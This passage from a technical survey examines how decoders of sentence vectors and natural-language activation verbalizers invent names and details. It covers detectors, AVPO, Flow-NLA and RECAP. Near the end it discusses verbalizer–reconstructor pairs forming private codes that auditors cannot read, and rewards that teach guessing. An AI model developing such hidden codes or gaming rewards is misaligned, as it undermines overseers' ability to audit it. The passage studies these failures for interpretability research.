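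But this edit changed many words at once, all pointing to the same animal, so it doesn't suggest that the reconstruction would have responded to the single invented phrase about a white jacket in the same description. The claims a passed test supports depend on the alternatives it excludes. If the alternatives describe unrelated conversations, passing is evidence that the subject is right. The test can support a name or date only if the alternatives differ in that name or date and someone knows from another source which version is true.

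## Whether outside checks and different training reduce fabrication

A score computed from the vector alone can't distinguish a true decoding from a false one, and re-encoding the text often fails to catch a wrong name. Checking whether a decoding is true requires other information, such as the source text or a second vector computed from it. Researchers have tried such checks, and have also trained decoders to fabricate less. Some of these remedies lower the rate of fabrication considerably, but a reader still can't rely on an individual decoded name.

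### The SONAR anomaly detector

In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026) report that some of the 1,024 numbers (dimensions) in each SONAR sentence vector are sensitive to perturbations and can indicate decoding anomalies. They also built a detector based on the consistency between successive encoding and decoding, and they describe it as accurate.

Comparing vectors one dimension at a time can reveal changes that barely affect cosine similarity. In a vector of length 1 with 1,024 entries, a typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.03. If one entry changes by 0.1, more than three times that magnitude, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still about 0.995.

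In successive encoding and decoding, the decoder turns a vector e into a text x₁, the encoder turns x₁ into a vector e₁, and the decoder turns e₁ into a text x₂. If decoding has failed and x₁ is garbled, e₁ will probably be far from e, and x₂ may well differ from x₁.

A fluent false claim leaves much less of a trace. If the decoder turns e, the vector of the Carl Reiner sentence, into the Billy Crystal sentence, the encoder then returns e₁, the vector of the Crystal sentence, and the decoder will probably write the Crystal sentence again. The only sign of the error is the small difference between e and e₁, which a detector would catch only if the host's name affects the dimensions it monitors. The published result concerns decoding anomalies, so it is evidence about breakdowns and doesn't measure how often unsupported claims are detected.

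Breakdowns are still worth detecting, especially in speech. Duquenne and colleagues trained speech encoders that place spoken sentences in the same space as written ones. A speech vector is in effect an estimate of the transcript's vector, and a poor recording could make that estimate one the decoder can't handle. But if the encoder encodes one surname as another, the result may be a normal vector for the wrong sentence. Allesiardo and colleagues also tried to correct anomalies by changing the dimensions of interest. Such a repair could make a vector decode normally without making the text true.

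### Checks that use the source text

Claim-by-claim comparison requires the source text and a judge, so an attacker who has only a stolen vector can't use it. An attacker or a researcher can test the decoder beforehand on texts they already have, and record its accuracy separately for names, dates and subjects. If the decoder gets 90% of subjects right but only 20% of names, those rates are a reasonable starting estimate of its accuracy on an unknown text of the same kind.

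Such a test depends on how reliable its judge is. Zhao and colleagues had five language models grade the same 2,000 answers against source texts. The rankings of the three strongest judges correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.88, which is reassuring, although similar models could make the same mistakes.

Hard negatives narrow the test to a single fact. They use pairs of similar texts with different answers to one question, like the two about who lent the book. A judge answers once from the text's own description and once from its partner's. Lek and colleagues compare the two results:

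separation = log [p(correct answer | matching description) / p(correct answer | partner's description)]

If the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 with the matching description and 0.2 with the other, the separation is log 4, or 1.39. A description containing only the fact that somebody lent a book has a separation of zero. For ordinary NLAs, the average separation over 658 pairs rose from roughly 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 within the first few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

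Each separation figure combines two effects. In the example, a judge with no description would give each answer 0.5. The matching description contributes log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and the partner's description contributes the other 0.92 by pointing to the wrong answer. The first part can't exceed 0.69, but the second has no upper limit, so a few cases where the partner's description makes the judge confident in the wrong answer can raise the average a lot. The test also requires somebody to construct the pairs, and it measures how well descriptions distinguish texts in general, not whether a particular description is true.

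### Giving the decoder the wrong vector

A shuffled-vector control measures how much a decoder's success depends on the vector it is given. The tester decodes the vector of text B and scores the result against text A. Any details that still match come from the decoder's prior or from what the two texts have in common. The control requires no new model, only a set of texts and their vectors.

To test whether a vector supplies a detail, the shuffled vectors should come from texts that share everything except that detail. Suppose a decoder names Billy Crystal in every sentence about an award ceremony, and he hosted 30% of the ceremonies in the test. With the right vectors, it names the right host 30% of the time. If the shuffled vectors come from recipes and weather reports, its score drops to zero, and the vector appears to supply the name. If they come from other award sentences, the score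 stays at 30%, which shows that the vector supplied only the subject.

A simpler control omits the decoded text. In tests on clinical summaries, Zhao and colleagues asked a language model about each patient without giving it any text. It got the patient's sex right 70% of the time and their age right to within two years 20% of the time. A decoder that gets sex right 70% of the time may therefore have recovered no information about it.

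### Agreement between decodings

When nobody has the source text, one possible check is to decode the vector several times, or with several decoders, and trust the details that recur. Repeated sampling requires only the vector, but comparing decoders also requires a second decoder that can decode vectors from the same encoder.

Agreement between decoders is strong evidence that their output is correct if they make independent mistakes. Suppose two such decoders each identify the host correctly 80% of the time and otherwise pick one of 14 wrong names at random. Both are right in 64% of cases, and they output the same wrong name in only 0.2²/14, or 0.3%, so a name they agree on is right 99.6% of the time.

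The calculation fails when neither decoder can read the name and both rely on the same prior. Suppose again that one host accounts for 30% of the sentences and 14 others for 5% each. If both decoders write the most likely name, they agree every time and are right 30% of the time, so their agreement gives the reader no information. If they sample names from the prior instead, they agree on 12.5% of the sentences, and the name they agree on is right only 23% of the time.

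Separate decoders often have similar priors because language models train on much of the same web text. Agreement on a rare name is therefore better evidence than agreement on a common one. If two decoders both produced "Di'Jonn Grizzell", the name almost certainly came from the vector, whereas both could easily produce "John Smith" from their priors alone. A vector from a second encoder, or from another layer of the same model, helps more than a second decoder because it may retain a detail that the first vector lost. But if a predictor gives every decoder the vector of the wrong sentence, their agreement cannot reveal the error.

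### AVPO

Zhao and colleagues try to reduce fabrication by changing both how a verbalizer answers questions and how it trains. Their method, Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization (AVPO), works as follows:

1. The target model reads a text of at most 64 tokens, and the method takes the activation at the last one. A small adapter turns this into 64 vectors for a language model to read, and the two learn to write out the source text. This is the inverter, and its first stage of training uses ordinary cross-entropy.
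2. The inverter writes eight reconstructions of each training text.
3. A second language model, the interpreter, reads each reconstruction and answers one question about the gist of the source and one about a detail. A judge grades the answers against the source text.
4. For each activation, the method pairs the best reconstruction with the worst, and the inverter trains to prefer the better one.
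5. In use, the interpreter answers any question from the reconstruction alone. It has no access to the activation or the source text.

The reward that ranks the reconstructions is

R = 0.35 · gist + 0.35 · detail + 0.30 · anchor

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The anchor reward is the overlap in proper nouns and numbers between the reconstruction and the source. The method keeps a pair only if the two rewards differ by more than 0.2 and the preferred text's anchor reward is at least as high as the other's. Heavily repetitive text can't be the preferred one.

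Direct preference optimization (DPO) then reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(β [log π(z⁺)/π₀(z⁺) − log π(z⁻)/π₀(z⁻)])

Here z⁺ is the preferred text and z⁻ the rejected one, π is the probability the inverter gives a text, π₀ is its value before this round of training, σ is the logistic function, and β is 0.1. At the start of each round, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of z⁺ and halves that of z⁻, the bracket becomes 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.626. In the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues repeat the process for up to six rounds, with new reconstructions each time.

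The contrast between good and bad texts was essential. In a smaller experiment with a single round, DPO raised the gist score from 25.4 to 33.4 out of 100, while training on the preferred texts alone raised it only to 25.7.

### Gains and costs on familiar text

Zhao and colleagues compare AVPO with three trained verbalizers that answer questions directly from the activation: Activation Oracle, LatentQA and the Universal Activation Verbalizer (UAV). The table shows results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Scores are out of 100. An output counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-token runs are repeats.

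| Method | Gist | Detail | Questions answered | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 38.0 | 46.5 | 99.9% | not applicable |
| LatentQA | 42.2 | 52.7 | 100% | not applicable |
| UAV | 45.4 | 53.1 | 100% | not applicable |
| AVPO, Llama inverter, before DPO | 41.5 | 50.0 | 97.1% | 0.6% |
| AVPO, Llama inverter, after DPO | 59.3 | 62.4 | 92.9% | 28.4% |
| AVPO, Qwen3-4B inverter, before DPO | 34.6 | 43.3 | 96.5% | 1.5% |
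| AVPO, Qwen3-4B inverter, after DPO | 62.5 | 62.3 | 88.9% | 36.6% |

The largest gains over the best baseline are 17.1 points on gist, with the Qwen inverter, and 9.3 points on detail, with the Llama inverter. More than a quarter of the outputs become repetitive, and with a Mistral-Small-24B inverter the share rises from 0.3% to 55.5%. The reconstructions also grow from under 30 words to nearly 50, which leaves room for more guesses. The lower answer rate is less clearly a drawback. The interpreter's instructions forbid it to reply that the text doesn't contain the answer, so when it refuses anyway, the reconstruction probably contained very little it could use.

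None of these scores counts unsupported claims, and DPO seems to have done little to improve names and numbers. In the single-round experiment, anchor overlap with the source fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228, even though the reward included it. On Wikipedia texts, the Llama inverter got worse at details after DPO, mostly because about 13% of its outputs collapsed into repetition. In the rest, it recovered about as many of the source's names and numbers as before, but a smaller share of the names and numbers it wrote matched the source, so it must have added more that didn't.

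The evaluation may also overstate how well AVPO works, because the same model, Qwen3-32B, provided both the rewards during training and the scores in this test. The inverter could have learned to write text that Qwen3-32B handles especially well.

### Patient names in unfamiliar text

The direct evidence on fabrication comes from the test with 250 clinical summaries unlike the training texts. Zhao and colleagues asked every method for the patient's name, age, sex, main complaint and one further finding. The complaint and finding columns are average grades out of 100 from a different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and the other columns are percentages of summaries.

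| Method | Correct name | False name | Age within two years | Correct sex | Complaint | Further finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 8 | 87 | 32 | 100 | 46 | 4 |
| Activation Oracle | 1 | 99 | 33 | 99 | 52 | 1 |
| LatentQA | 9 | 90 | 39 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| AVPO, before DPO | 0 | 6 | 49 | 96 | 38 | 11 |
| AVPO, after DPO | 3 | 10 | 27 | 70 | 51 | 12 |
| Interpreter with no text | 0 | 0 | 20 | 70 | 11 | 0 |
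| Interpreter with the source text | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

AVPO invents far fewer names than the other verbalizers, but preference training can't be the reason, because the rate was at its lowest, 6%, before that training and rose to 10% after it. A more likely reason is that AVPO separates decoding from answering. Its inverter never sees the question, and if the reconstruction mentions no patient by name, the interpreter usually doesn't supply one. The three baselines were trained on questions that always had an answer, so they give a name when asked for one.

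A low overall rate of fabrication doesn't mean that any given name is reliable. After DPO, AVPO gives a correct name in 3% of cases and a false one in 10%, so about three in four of its names are wrong. Before DPO, every name it gave was wrong.

The other columns show that accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70% with DPO, which is what the interpreter achieves with no text. Accuracy on age fell to 27%, only a little above the no-text score of 20%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happened because their rewards rarely emphasized such attributes. They count false names but not false ages, so some of the wrong ages may be uncounted fabrications. The sample is also narrow, since the 250 summaries describe only ten fictitious patients.

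### How a source-based reward can teach guessing

AVPO's rewards depend on the source text, but they discourage invention only weakly. Suppose the source contains three names or numbers, and the reconstruction has one of them and no others. Its anchor score is 2 · 1/(3 + 1), or 0.5. Adding another name raises the score to 0.8 if the name is right and lowers it to 0.4 if it is wrong, so guessing raises the score on average whenever the guess has more than a 25% chance of being right.

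If the detail question asks for that name, the threshold is much lower. A wrong answer and a missing answer both score zero, so the detail reward has no penalty for guessing. With the weights above, and p as the chance that the guess is right, the expected change in the total reward is

0.35p + 0.30(0.4p − 0.1) = 0.47p − 0.03

This is positive whenever p is above about 6%. Naming the most likely host, a guess that is right 30% of the time, therefore earns more reward on average than leaving the host out.

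Choosing the best of eight samples can also push the inverter towards common names. The earlier inverter can't tell the hosts apart and samples them at their true frequencies. When the common host is the right one, at least one of the eight samples will name him 94% of the time, compared with 34% for each of the rarer hosts. The common host is right for 30% of the texts but would make up about 55% of the correct names among the preferred reconstructions. Training on those preferences would make the inverter choose him more often, which would raise its accuracy without teaching it to extract any more information from the vector.

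Guessing can't explain all of AVPO's improvement. On 250 harmful requests from safety benchmarks, also unlike the training texts, the score for identifying what the user wanted rose from 64 to 77 after DPO, compared with 7 for an interpreter with no text. The inverter must be recovering more about the subject from the vector. The main comparison can't show whether guessing explains the improvement in details, because it has no shuffled-vector or no-text control. Running the inverter on shuffled vectors before and after DPO would show whether its score also rises when the vector belongs to another text of the same kind.

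### What point reconstruction can't reward

Lek and colleagues instead leave the source text out of the reward. They argue that the usual NLA reward, which they call point reconstruction, does not count some of the information in a description, and they replace it with one that counts more of it.

Let H be an activation, z its description, and u the reconstructor's prediction. H and u both have length 1, so the squared error between them is 2 − 2u · H.

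Many activations could have led to the same description. If μ(z) is their average, the expected error is 2 − 2u · μ(z). The best prediction points in the same direction as μ(z), which gives

lowest expected error = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The possible activations affect the best reward only through their average. Two descriptions with equal averages get the same best reward, even if they leave very different sets of activations possible.

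Their example has four equally likely activations: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). Without a description, the average is (0, 0) and the lowest expected error is 2. A true description, "horizontal", rules out up and down, but right and left also average to (0, 0), so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gains nothing by writing it.

### The denoising reward

Flow-NLA, the method that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description:

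x = aH + bε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and the reconstructor must identify which part of x is noise. A description can now help by ruling out activations that the noisy copy leaves possible.

In the four-direction example, suppose the true activation is right, a and b are both 0.71, and the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5), which is equally close to right and up. Without a description, the best estimate of the activation is about (0.30, 0.30), with a squared error of 0.58. The description "horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate becomes (0.61, 0) and the error drops to 0.15. The verbalizer now gets some reward for a true but incomplete description.

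The full reward adds up the error in the predicted noise, ε̂, over many noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ, with λ = log(a²/b²) running from −8 to 8

At the top of this range, the noisy copy is almost clean and reveals the activation regardless of the description. At the bottom, the copy is nearly all noise, and only the average matters, as in point reconstruction. A description such as "horizontal" is useful at the levels in between. In the example, it raises the ideal reward by about log 2, the value of ruling out two of four equally likely possibilities.

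Lek and colleagues trained Flow-NLA on three models and compared it with their reruns of the standard method. They measured assertion risk and confabulated token coverage, as they did for the released NLAs. The last column shows how often the judge picked the true continuation from ten candidates.

| Target model | Method | Assertion risk | Confabulated token coverage | Writing defects per description | Continuation accuracy |
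|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 68.3% | 1.63 | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 54.7% | 0.99 | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 44.2% | 1.38 | 96.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 33.8% | 0.89 | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 41.5% | 1.50 | 96.0% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 38.9% | 0.75 | 95.4% |

The share of unsupported claims falls by 8.5 to 17 points, and the descriptions identify their texts almost as well as before. As one measure of usefulness, the judge predicted from each description whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. The judge's score rose by 2.4 points for Gemma but fell by 2.0 for Qwen and 4.0 for Apertus.

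Much of Flow-NLA's improvement lies in avoiding the rise in assertion risk seen with standard training. The risk stays near its starting level or falls below it, but the verbalizer appears to keep most of the guessing it learned from the supervised summaries.

It is also unclear why a denoising reward should reduce fabrication. The four-direction argument shows that the new reward can credit more kinds of information, but not that the words carrying the information must be true. A false but useful code, such as "Loyola" for any American campus, could still increase the reward. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may still favor unsupported wording, and that differences in how they ran the models limit how much of the change they can attribute to the reward.

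### Rewarding matches, or changing the target model

A more direct remedy is to reward an NLA's verbalizer for names and numbers that occur in the source text. A 2026 forum post describes a preliminary trial of this on a single model. Over 800 further training steps, the share of names and numbers with an exact match in the source rose from about 12% to 42%, while reconstruction stayed about the same. Most names and numbers still had no match, and a matching name can appear in a false claim. For example, a description could say that Crystal hosted the ceremony and get full credit because the source mentions him as a guest.

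Lek and colleagues raise a different objection, that source-based training would bias NLA descriptions away from information that only the activation contains. That information is the reason to use an NLA. For example, a source-based reward would have discouraged the references to Russian that led Anthropic's team to the faulty training data.

Dingeto found that remedies that leave the target model unchanged didn't remove the private codes that formed between the verbalizer and reconstructor in artificial stories. Flow-NLA also leaves the target unchanged and lowers assertion risk, but this doesn't conflict with Dingeto's result because nobody has tested Flow-NLA for such codes. Dingeto's own remedy, RECAP, trains the target model to make chosen kinds of content easier to decode from its activations. An independent model, called a probe, can then read the activation directly to check the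 verbalizer's claims about that content.

The probe scores a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% of the time without it. Because the probe doesn't write text, it shouldn't favor a name just because it is common in sentences about award ceremonies. But the probe covers only content that somebody chose in advance, and RECAP alters the model that the auditor is examining.
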